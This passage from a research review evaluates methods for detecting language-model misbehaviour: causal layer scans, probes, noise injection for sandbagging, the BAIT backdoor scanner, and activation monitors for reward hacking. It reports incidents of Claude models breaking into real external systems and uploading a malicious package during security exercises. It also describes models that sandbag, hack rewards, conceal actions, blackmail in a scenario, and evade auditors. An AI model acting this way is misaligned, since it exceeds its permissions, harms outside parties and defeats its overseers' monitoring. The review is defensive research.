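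Claims about where misbehaviour arises describe the *unmodified* model, so a misleading intervention can make them false. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many layers help to make a lie credible, based on layer effects that were high and even. These effects could also appear if the model's preference for the first word of a lie over other words were fragile, so that almost any disturbance lowered that word's logit.

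### Controls for a claim about location

The simplest control is to intervene on the same number of random components of the same size. Yu and colleagues ran several such checks on simulated Slack tasks. They copied activations from runs where an injected command succeeded into runs where the model resisted it. At layer 20, this made the attack succeed in 65.4% of cases. The rate was 5.6% with a random direction, 6.1% with a random state from the same layer and 7.5% when they patched a different position, so general disruption cannot explain most of the effect. A 32-layer model has too few layers for a large random comparison, so studies that skip whole layers should also measure how much each skip damages ordinary answers.

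Researchers should also try different replacement values, such as zero, an average and values from several other prompts. If a layer seems to matter only when they set it to zero, the choice of zero may be causing the effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest also holding the rescaling factor at its normal value, which removes one source of apparent compensation. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far each intervention moves the model from its natural states.

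Joint interventions are the main check for compensation, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts changed together. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 groups of three. Kumar and Ahuja criticise earlier methods for choosing all their changes at once from separate estimates, which ignores how the changes interact. LOCA chooses its changes step by step to avoid this problem. Its search is much faster than testing every combination, but it can still miss two parts that have an effect only when both change.

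Finally, claims about harmful behaviour should be based on complete answers, because a change in the first token may only change the wording. Kumar and Ahuja used the first token because generating a full answer for every possible patch would take too much computation. A study can use first tokens to narrow thousands of interventions to a few dozen, then generate full answers to both harmful and harmless requests under each remaining intervention.

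## Do the detectors work on prompts and models they were not trained on?

In the main LLMScan tests, each detector faced prompts from the same source, and on the same model, as those in its training data. An operator cannot choose what users type and may replace the model every few months. Four kinds of change matter:

| What is new | Example | Tests of causal scans | Tests of detectors that read a single run |
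|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Train on GCG, test on PAIR | Yes, with related attacks | Yes |
| The dataset | Train on one collection of harmful requests, test on another | Only on other parts of the same collection | Yes |
| The misbehaviour | Train on lies, test on backdoors | No | Rarely |
| The model | Train on Llama, test on Qwen | No | Yes, usually with new labelled examples |

### New attacks

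Zhao and colleagues trained detectors on half of their GCG and AutoDAN jailbreaks, then tested them on the other half and on two attacks that were not in the training data, AmpleGCG and PAIR. The table gives the average F1 score across their three models.

| Features | GCG | AmpleGCG (new) | AutoDAN | PAIR (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token (intervention) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Layer (intervention) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
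| Neuron (reading) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Representation (reading) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Layer consistency (reading) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The new attacks were barely harder to detect than the familiar ones, and the best reading methods still outperformed interventions. Scores fell most on Llama-3.1, where the layer score dropped from 0.92 on GCG to 0.80 on AmpleGCG and the layer-consistency score dropped from 0.97 to 0.84.

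But each new attack closely resembles one in the training data. AmpleGCG is a language model trained on successful attacks to write GCG-like strings. AutoDAN and PAIR both use automatic rewriting to produce readable prompts. The token scores reflect these two families, with low scores for the strings and higher ones for the readable prompts. Training on one family and testing on the other would be a harder test.

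The requests behind the jailbreaks were not new either. The team used each method to make 500 jailbreaks from the requests in AdvBench, which has only about 500. If they used each request once per method, at least half of the requests behind the "new" attacks had already appeared in training in another form. The neuron detector reportedly caught every jailbreak of all four kinds on all three models, as we would expect if it recognised AdvBench's subject matter regardless of the jailbreak method.

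In a stricter test, SALO, the detector that Hu and colleagues designed from patching results, caught most GCG and AutoDAN prompts although its training data contained no known jailbreaks. The linear probe in the same study caught nearly all AutoDAN prompts on two models but missed most of them on Mistral, so good transfer on one model does not guarantee it on another. Inputs optimised against a particular monitor can also lower its accuracy.

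### New datasets

Zhao and colleagues trained toxicity detectors on one part of a collection of web text and tested them on two others, one sexually explicit and one severely toxic. The layer features had an average F1 of 0.84 on the first part, and 0.84 and 0.86 on the other two. This is the closest that causal scans have come to a test on a new dataset, but all three parts came from the same collection.

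Probes have had much harder tests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token in the final layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On other prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. The team then tried three unfamiliar datasets:

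| Model and harmful training data | Same sources | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The paper's text reports drops in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, but some of the drops on Dolly were as small as 4 points. On the two harmful datasets, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points. Those datasets contain no benign prompts, so accuracy on them is the detection rate. The probes mostly failed by missing harmful requests, and even the best probe detected only 43% of those in AdvBench.

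Random guessing would have caught half, so the probes must have learned a pattern that misled them. The format of the prompts is a likely explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most prompts in Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench are instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as benign would do very well in training but then classify nearly all of AdvBench as benign.

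A badly placed threshold could also explain part of the failure. A lower threshold would not have completely fixed the probe for Gemma-3-27B, which flagged 10% of the benign Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts, but those figures are compatible with any AUC up to about 0.90. The accuracies show that the probes failed as the team had set them up, but not how well they still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones.

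### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues ran further experiments to find out what the probes were responding to. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. On data similar to its training data, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A classifier could therefore do well on the original tests without understanding the requests, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

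Next, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb might become one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as benign. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes were evidently responding to how the requests were phrased.

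The harmful content did have some influence, since the probes flagged nearly all the original prompts but fewer of the cleaned ones. Some cleaned prompts were probably also strange, because GPT-4o was instructed to use harmless words that resembled the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Rewording may have helped partly by making such sentences more natural.

Individual words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set that includes a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Changing the type of classifier did not solve the problem. Neither did changing the layer or using models without safety training, and the detection rate on AdvBench never exceeded 47% in those tests. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, still had 94% to 98% accuracy on data similar to their training data.

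Yet three of the models answered correctly in 96.5% to 100% of cases when the team asked them whether a prompt was harmful, including on HarmBench and AdvBench.

### Broader training data

A probe trained on more varied data transferred much better. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* presents HERALD, a detector that finds a harm direction for each layer and measures how far the last token's activations point along it, giving one number per layer. HERALD summarises this sequence with seven features, such as the final value, how steadily the values rise and the layer where they first become high. A very small network then uses these features to classify the prompt.

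The training data came from WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and benign prompts. The table compares HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B with the best of four separate safety classifiers on each dataset. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over the harmful and benign classes.

| Dataset | HERALD | Best separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (familiar) | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 98.4 | 98.5 |
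| HarmBench | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| XSTest | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| Aegis | 84.1 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.5 | 81.5 |
| ToxicChat | 64.9 | 78.9 |

HERALD averaged 86.3 on the seven new datasets, the same as its score on the familiar one. The XSTest result is especially encouraging because the earlier probes flagged many of that dataset's safe prompts.

Some of the other high scores are less impressive. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would do well on them. WildJailbreak comes from the same institute as WildGuardMix, and both include jailbreaks written with the same automated method.

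HERALD did worst on ToxicChat, a set of real messages from chatbot users. The paper suggests that much of the harm in these messages is implicit or depends on context, and that WildGuardMix contains too few examples of this kind. ToxicChat was also difficult for the separate classifiers, one of which scored only 52.9, so some of the difficulty comes from the dataset. But HERALD scored 14 points below the best of them, which suggests that its harm directions did not transfer well.

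Following the signal across layers contributed little to these results. Using only the final layer's value lowered the average on Llama from 86.3 to 84.7. HERALD's more varied training data is a more likely reason why it did so much better than Wang and colleagues' probes.

A third study supports this explanation. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat. They repeatedly trained a linear probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one they had left out. Nine datasets contained malicious prompts, which they ranked against a shared pool of benign ones:

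| Model | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC | Mean detection rate with 1% false positives | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 31% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 30% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.83 | 18% | 2% |

This result can be compared directly with the earlier failure because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, using probes that read the last token near the end of the network. Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on their training data, and flagged 6% or 14% of the benign Dolly prompts. David and Fomin's probe caught 78% with 1% false positives. Its training data included many different attacks and HarmBench, a collection similar to AdvBench.

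A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks when few false positives are allowed. On WildJailbreak, the probe for Gemma had an AUC of 0.96 but caught only 8% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that false-positive rate is too high when harmful requests are rare.

Asking the model to judge the prompt improved these results. David and Fomin followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify that message as malicious or benign, and had the probe read the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it does not affect the answer. The average detection rate rose to 51% on Llama, 42% on Gemma and 35% on Qwen. This fits the earlier finding that models can recognise harmful prompts when asked, even if a probe trained on narrow data cannot.

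Replacing "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised the AUC on Llama and Gemma almost as much as the original words did. But on Llama, the detection rate at 1% false positives was then lower than with no instruction. The malicious datasets may share a style that distinguishes them from ordinary chat, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

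### Do causal features transfer better?

We might expect a detector to keep working when the prompts change if it uses internal features that cause the model's answer, rather than features that only correlate with it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, although they predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, not whether it would misbehave.

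Their main method, counterfactual simulation, requires an account of how the model solves a task. In sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, the model has to supply the right name. The team used patching to find the part of the residual stream that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. To check the model's answer to a new sentence, they copy that part from its run into runs on other sentences, which the model normally completes correctly. If the copied value means "second", the model should now answer "Tom" in a sentence about Anna and Tom. If this works in most of the runs, the model has probably computed the value properly and its answer to the new sentence is probably right.

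Huang and colleagues used five tasks and changed the prompts in ten ways that should not affect the right answer. The table shows AUC before and after four of these changes. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, and "confidence" is based on the probability the model assigns to its own answer.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a price is in a range; new currency | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
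| Supplying the right name; new language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam; distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Withholding knowledge of Harry Potter; new wording | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On the price task, the probe predicted better than counterfactual simulation until the currency changed, so choosing between them based on familiar data would have meant picking the worse method for the new currency. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested.

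Part of the advantage comes from knowing which activations to read. A probe on the activations that patching had identified had an average AUC of 0.78 over the ten changes, compared with 0.71 for a probe on the last token. A detector can therefore get some of the benefit without intervening on the model during use, as with SALO.

These results offer limited support for causal scans. LLMScan skips every layer without knowing what each one represents, whereas counterfactual simulation tests a single value whose role the team has already established. Nobody has an equally well-tested account of how a model decides to lie or to comply with a jailbreak. Simulation's advantage was least clear on the Harry Potter task, the closest of the five to a safety problem. With longer prompts, one version of the confidence score reached 0.93 and simulation reached 0.86. Simulation also needs a separate run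 for every sentence that receives the copied value, and the team's method for locating values assumes that the model represents them linearly.

Representations that affect a model's answer also don't always help predict whether the answer will be correct. Huang and colleagues found that some representations in early layers had strong effects on the answer but were poor predictors of its correctness, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it later makes a mistake.

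The components with the largest causal effects also do not always represent the same thing across formats. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied how four models represent relations such as "opposite of". They gave examples of each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the attention heads by how much patching them restored the right answer, and separately by how consistently they represented the relation across formats. The top 20 heads in each ranking had at most four in common.

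For each list, the team added up the outputs of the top heads and inserted the sum into Llama-3.1-70B to make it produce the opposite of "salty". With English examples, both sets of heads made "sweet" much more likely. With multiple-choice examples, the heads chosen by patching mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, while the heads chosen for consistency still raised the probability of "sweet".

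Opiełka and colleagues were steering a model, not detecting misbehaviour, but their results suggest that a detector built on the heads with the largest effects could learn the format of its training prompts. To avoid this, researchers would have to select features for their consistency across formats as well as for their effects. The steering results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who isolated a particular value instead of taking the whole output of several heads.

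### New misbehaviours

None of these studies trains a detector on one kind of misbehaviour and tests it on another. David and Fomin come closest, since their datasets include both jailbreaks and prompt injections. But when they left out one set of injections, they still trained on others.

The LLMScan results suggest that a detector trained on one misbehaviour would have difficulty detecting another, since layer effects were usually more even for lies but less even for successful jailbreaks. A detector trained on lies might therefore give refusals higher misbehaviour scores than compliance, resulting in an AUC below 0.5. Training one detector on several misbehaviours might work better, but it would still need examples of each.

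### New models

An ordinary probe trained on one model cannot be used on another, because a given position in the residual stream means different things in different models and the streams often differ in size. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ACT-ViT, which detects wrong answers. ACT-ViT treats a model's activations like an image, with layers and tokens as the two dimensions and the values at each point as the colours. A separate linear adapter for each language model converts these values into a common format, and a single network of a type designed for images then classifies the result.

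To test transfer across three models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and five datasets, the team trained ACT-ViT on two of the models, froze the shared network and trained only a new adapter for the third. ACT-ViT beat the best ordinary probe in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, with an average AUC of 0.847 compared with 0.826.

Training the new adapter still required labelled answers from the new model. A version of ACT-ViT trained from scratch on each combination had an average AUC of 0.844, so training the shared network on other models added only 0.003. Most of the improvement over probes came from reading many layers and tokens instead of a single layer and token.

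Transfer was more useful when labels were scarce. In a test on a new dataset with Mistral, a model ACT-ViT had already been trained on, adapting ACT-ViT with 1,000 labelled answers gave better results than training a probe on 10,000. ACT-ViT also worked on new datasets without any new labels, as long as it had an adapter for the model. In 13 of 15 cases, it did better than scores based on the model's output probabilities.

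These numbers can still depend on how researchers split their data between training and testing. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) tested ACT-ViT on several answers to each question. On one set of questions with Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC was 0.90 when other answers to the same questions were in the training data and 0.84 when the questions were new. A detector can apparently learn which questions a model tends to get wrong, which doesn't help with new questions.

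Detectors can work without adapters if they use measurements that have the same form in every model. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, Fabrizio and Guy describe LOS-Net, which uses a model's output probabilities, sorted by size. When tested on detecting whether a model had seen a text during training, LOS-Net transferred well to other models without new labels.

A detector trained on one model's causal maps can also be run on maps from some other models, because the five token statistics exist for any model and two models with the same number of layers produce maps of the same size. But similar maps may not mean the same thing in different models. Lies gave flat layer profiles in most of the LLMScan models but sharp peaks in Llama-3.1, so a detector trained on Llama-2 might well misjudge the newer model. Zhang and colleagues could test this without new data, because three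 of the four models they scanned have 32 layers, by training a detector on the maps from one of the three and running it on the maps from the other two.

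## Can causal methods find misbehaviour that the prompt does not reveal?

In most tests of causal scans, the prompt contained a sign of possible misbehaviour, such as an instruction to lie, a trigger word or a harmful request. But models can also misbehave when given ordinary input. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging), or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task (reward hacking). It may also have learned an aim that its developers don't know about, or take a harmful action while working as an agent on a legitimate task.

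Agents are especially difficult for LLMScan because its layer scan measures effects on the first token of a response, and the harmful act may come much later. In one real incident, Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions and first published malicious software at around action 1,400. None of the tests of LLMScan described earlier covers sandbagging, reward hacking or harmful actions by agents. The interventions that researchers have tried on these problems usually examine a whole model or a finished answer rather than a single prompt as it arrives.

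### Adding noise to the weights

A sandbagging model has the skill to answer correctly but also has some mechanism that suppresses the right answers. Random damage might break the mechanism before it breaks the skill, so the model's score would rise. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea by adding random numbers to the models' weights. They increased the size of the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five different sets of random numbers, and ran the same test each time. Their measure is the improvement ratio

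φ = m / b,

where b is the normal score and m is the best score with noise. A model that scores 30% normally and 60% at best has a ratio of 2.

| Setting | Ratio when trying | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Six models told to answer badly | 1.00–1.14 | 1.18–10.29 |
| Two models that need a password to perform well | 1.00–1.01 | 3.12–5.00 |
| Mistral Large with an incentive to fail | 1.08 | 1.52 |

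A classifier trained on the ratios of all but one model was right 96% of the time on the model left out. But a high ratio doesn't always mean a skill has returned. If a model told to answer wrongly scored 8% on questions with four options, noise that reduced it to guessing would raise its score to 25%, a ratio of about 3.

The password-locked models are the closest to hidden misbehaviour, since their training made them underperform on ordinary questions. Mistral Large is the most realistic case. While looking through files, it read in a note that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. It then solved 66.6% of 30 problems, despite instructions to do its best. Two noisy versions solved all 30. If each answer had an independent two-thirds chance of being right, the probability of at least one perfect score in 500 attempts would be about 1 in 400, so luck is an unlikely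 explanation. But noise wasn't needed to catch this model, because it wrote in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to protect its deployment.

The UK AI Security Institute tried the method on models designed to avoid detection. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones. The first team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, that set off deception probes. Without retraining the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly.

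The researchers tried noise injection after the contest. The average ratio was 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. If both sets of ratios are roughly normal, the AUC is only about 0.66. Models that the team had only prompted to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2, so the earlier success probably depended partly on how easily noise disrupts an instruction in the prompt.

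A more targeted change to the weights worked better. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance. Oak, a model that sandbagged only on hacking exercises, became 35 percentage points more accurate on them. The same training raised a harmless model's score on science questions by 10 points, so a rise in score did not prove sandbagging. During the contest, the second team missed Oak because it ran out of time to try this training on tasks with software tools. The team classified two of the five models correctly.

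### Tracing a bad answer back to features

OpenAI researchers have used a different approach to find out why a model sometimes gives a bad answer to a prompt that it can also answer well. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, started with a sparse autoencoder that has about two million features. They wanted to know how much less likely a bad answer would become if each feature returned to its average value. Testing this directly would take a separate run for every feature, so they estimated it from the slope of the loss, a number that is high when an answer is improbable:

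δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d).

Here a is the activations at one token of the prompt, ā is their average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is how fast the loss changes as the activations change. Suppose a feature is 4 units above average, and each unit lowers the loss of the bad answer by 0.5. Then δ is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If each unit lowers the loss of a good answer to the same prompt by 0.1, δ for that answer is 0.4. The difference, 1.6, estimates how much more the feature lowers the loss of the bad answer than that of the good one.

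This design removes the confound that weakened the LLMScan tests, because both answers follow the same prompt. The shared prompt also rules out advance warning, because its activations are identical whichever answer the model samples. Only g differs, and the researchers can't calculate it until they have the answers.

The researchers studied two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the largest differences and tested them by steering, which means pushing activations along a feature's direction. Suppressing many of the features made the faulty models behave better, and strengthening them made well-behaved models worse. On average, these effects were larger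 than those of 100 features chosen because their activations differed most between the faulty and the well-behaved model.

The same feature ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsements by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory text. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a feature that makes almost any answer more extreme could raise both scores without being the specific reason for the original misbehaviour. The estimate is also unreliable if the slope changes much between the feature's actual value and its average, so the steering check matters.

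### Finding a backdoor without its trigger

Someone who downloads a model may not know whether it has a backdoor or what triggers it. BAIT, a method published in 2025, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. In training, a backdoored model repeatedly saw the same text after the trigger, so each token of that text strongly predicts the next. If the answer begins with the first token of the planted text, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

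BAIT therefore intervenes on the answer. For a range of harmless prompts, it tries every token in the vocabulary as the answer's first token. After an ordinary word such as "The", the continuation varies with the prompt, but after the first token of a planted text, the same continuation is highly probable whatever the prompt. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests that flagged a model when its score for this consistency exceeded 0.9. BAIT doesn't need access to internal values, so the tests could include three closed OpenAI models, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which researchers had planted backdoors through the company's fine-tuning service.

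*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 across 153 models, which covered eight designs and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for the alternatives. This AUC measures how well BAIT separates backdoored models from clean ones, so we can't compare it with LLMScan's similar average, which measures how well LLMScan separates prompts.

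BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for a fixed text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the method relies on the model reproducing the entire planted output from its first token. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has no single output to find, because every request gets a different answer. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has none either, because the same security flaw can appear in many different programs. BAIT would probably also miss misbehaviour that arose by accident in training, because nobody planted a text.

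### Reading activations during the answer

A monitor that reads activations can follow the whole answer as the model writes it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit weaknesses in how they will be judged. For each of the last four layers, a linear classifier used sparse-autoencoder features to estimate at every token whether the activations came from the hacking version. The monitor averaged these estimates over tokens and layers and raised a warning at 0.5 or above.

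The team then tested the monitor on versions of the model trained on a mix of ordinary and hacking examples. The table compares its F1 scores with those of GPT-4o, which judged the finished answers.

| Hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
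| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

All versions received the same prompts, so the monitor can't have succeeded by recognising their wording. But its training labels recorded which version of the model was running, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so it may have learned to recognise the effects of the extra training in general. The F1 scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what percentage of answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If it was 82%, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.90.

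The best time to read the activations depended on the model. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the monitor's score peaked early for Llama but rose towards the end for Qwen. A detector that stopped after the first token would therefore have missed the strongest signal in Qwen.

Detecting a hack in progress is easier than predicting an action before the model begins it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports three experiments in which promising signals failed to predict actions reliably. One signal was a direction that perfectly separated a specially trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original (AUC 1.000). It never reached its warning threshold in 143 contexts checked just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe answer the researchers had begun for it. A signal can evidently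 identify a version of a model, as the reward-hacking monitor learned to do, without predicting what that version will do next.

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801, which is well above chance, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. The signal also did not carry over well to new subjects. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, five of the six combinations brought no improvement.

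The third experiment used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. Two versions of the scenario began with the same text, and, as expected, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the texts differed. This limits every early-warning system, because if an email that arrives at step 20 leads the model to blackmail someone, no reading of its internal states at step 10 can show that it will.

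### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Reading activations might still help explain an action after it has happened. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CHIVE, an automated system from researchers at Anthropic and its fellows programme. CHIVE collects 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and another model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

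In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program in which the function call `randomNum(10, 2)` returned numbers from 2 to 11. It wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the mistakes. Unlike LLMScan's token scan, CHIVE makes meaningful edits and counts how often the behaviour occurs in complete answers.

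The team used these experiments to test tools that read activations. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. Opus made some predictions from the text alone and others with up to five uses of a tool. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) and an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

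None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly attributed the behaviour to that part of the prompt in only 0.6% of cases.

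CHIVE did not compare reading with steering or patching. The team excluded interventions because an agent that could change the prompt or the activations could nearly run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The behaviours were also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and more elaborate misconduct may have clearer internal representations. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, including those in Anthropic's own reports. One such report, the system card for Claude Mythos 5, concludes from interpretability evidence that the model is aware that its reckless actions are "transgressive". Even if that conclusion is right, it doesn't establish that the model would have acted differently without that awareness.

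### Explaining real break-ins

Anthropic has also used interventions to investigate real misbehaviour. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. The models were told to find a secret on a simulated target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and in July Anthropic had accepted this as the apparent reason for the attacks.

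Anthropic later tested that explanation by editing the transcript and letting the model continue from the same point. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. An unambiguous statement that the target was a live system on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

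A different edit revealed what mattered to Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target:

| Change to the transcript | Continuations that still accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

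The model had already described the company as real, so adding more evidence that it was real made little difference. Telling the model that it lacked permission had a large effect. Reading the transcript could have suggested this explanation, but making the edits was a way to test it.

The investigation also illustrates why such tests need controls. An internal research model stopped its attack in 5.5% of continuations from one point. When Anthropic edited the model's reasoning to state that the environment was real, it stopped every time. A neutral insertion raised the rate to 14%, so interrupting the reasoning may itself have had some effect. The edited transcripts were also imperfect copies of the original situation. Another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems, and the transcripts already contained misconduct, which may have made the model more likely to continue.

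Anthropic read activations in this investigation but did not report changing them. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, the natural-language autoencoder's output suggested that the model believed the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the autoencoder's output can include fabricated content.

### Steering destructive behaviour

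Anthropic changed internal values in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to study destructive actions. It steered the model along directions that represent emotions, a method it had also used to shift a model's preferences between activities. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made the model pause and reason more often. Anthropic's system card explains this partly in terms of emotion.

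Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the directions may instead represent the kind of situation the model is in, such as having a clear path to its goal or facing a risk. They may overlap with emotions because people describe situations in emotional language. Steering towards "paranoia" reduced destructive actions, and so did steering towards "perfectionist", which is a personality trait, not an emotion. Both could make the model treat the situation as one that calls for care.

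We can't distinguish between these explanations from the steering results alone, because each predicts that pushing along the direction will change behaviour. Anthropic used other tools to analyse episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, and Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions in those episodes. If features for concealment were active while the emotion directions showed no change, a monitor based on emotions would miss that behaviour. Another check is to compare steering with emotions to steering with unrelated directions. When Fomin and colleagues did this in Gemma, using directions that included ones for cats, weather and sports, the effects of steering with emotions looked less specific.
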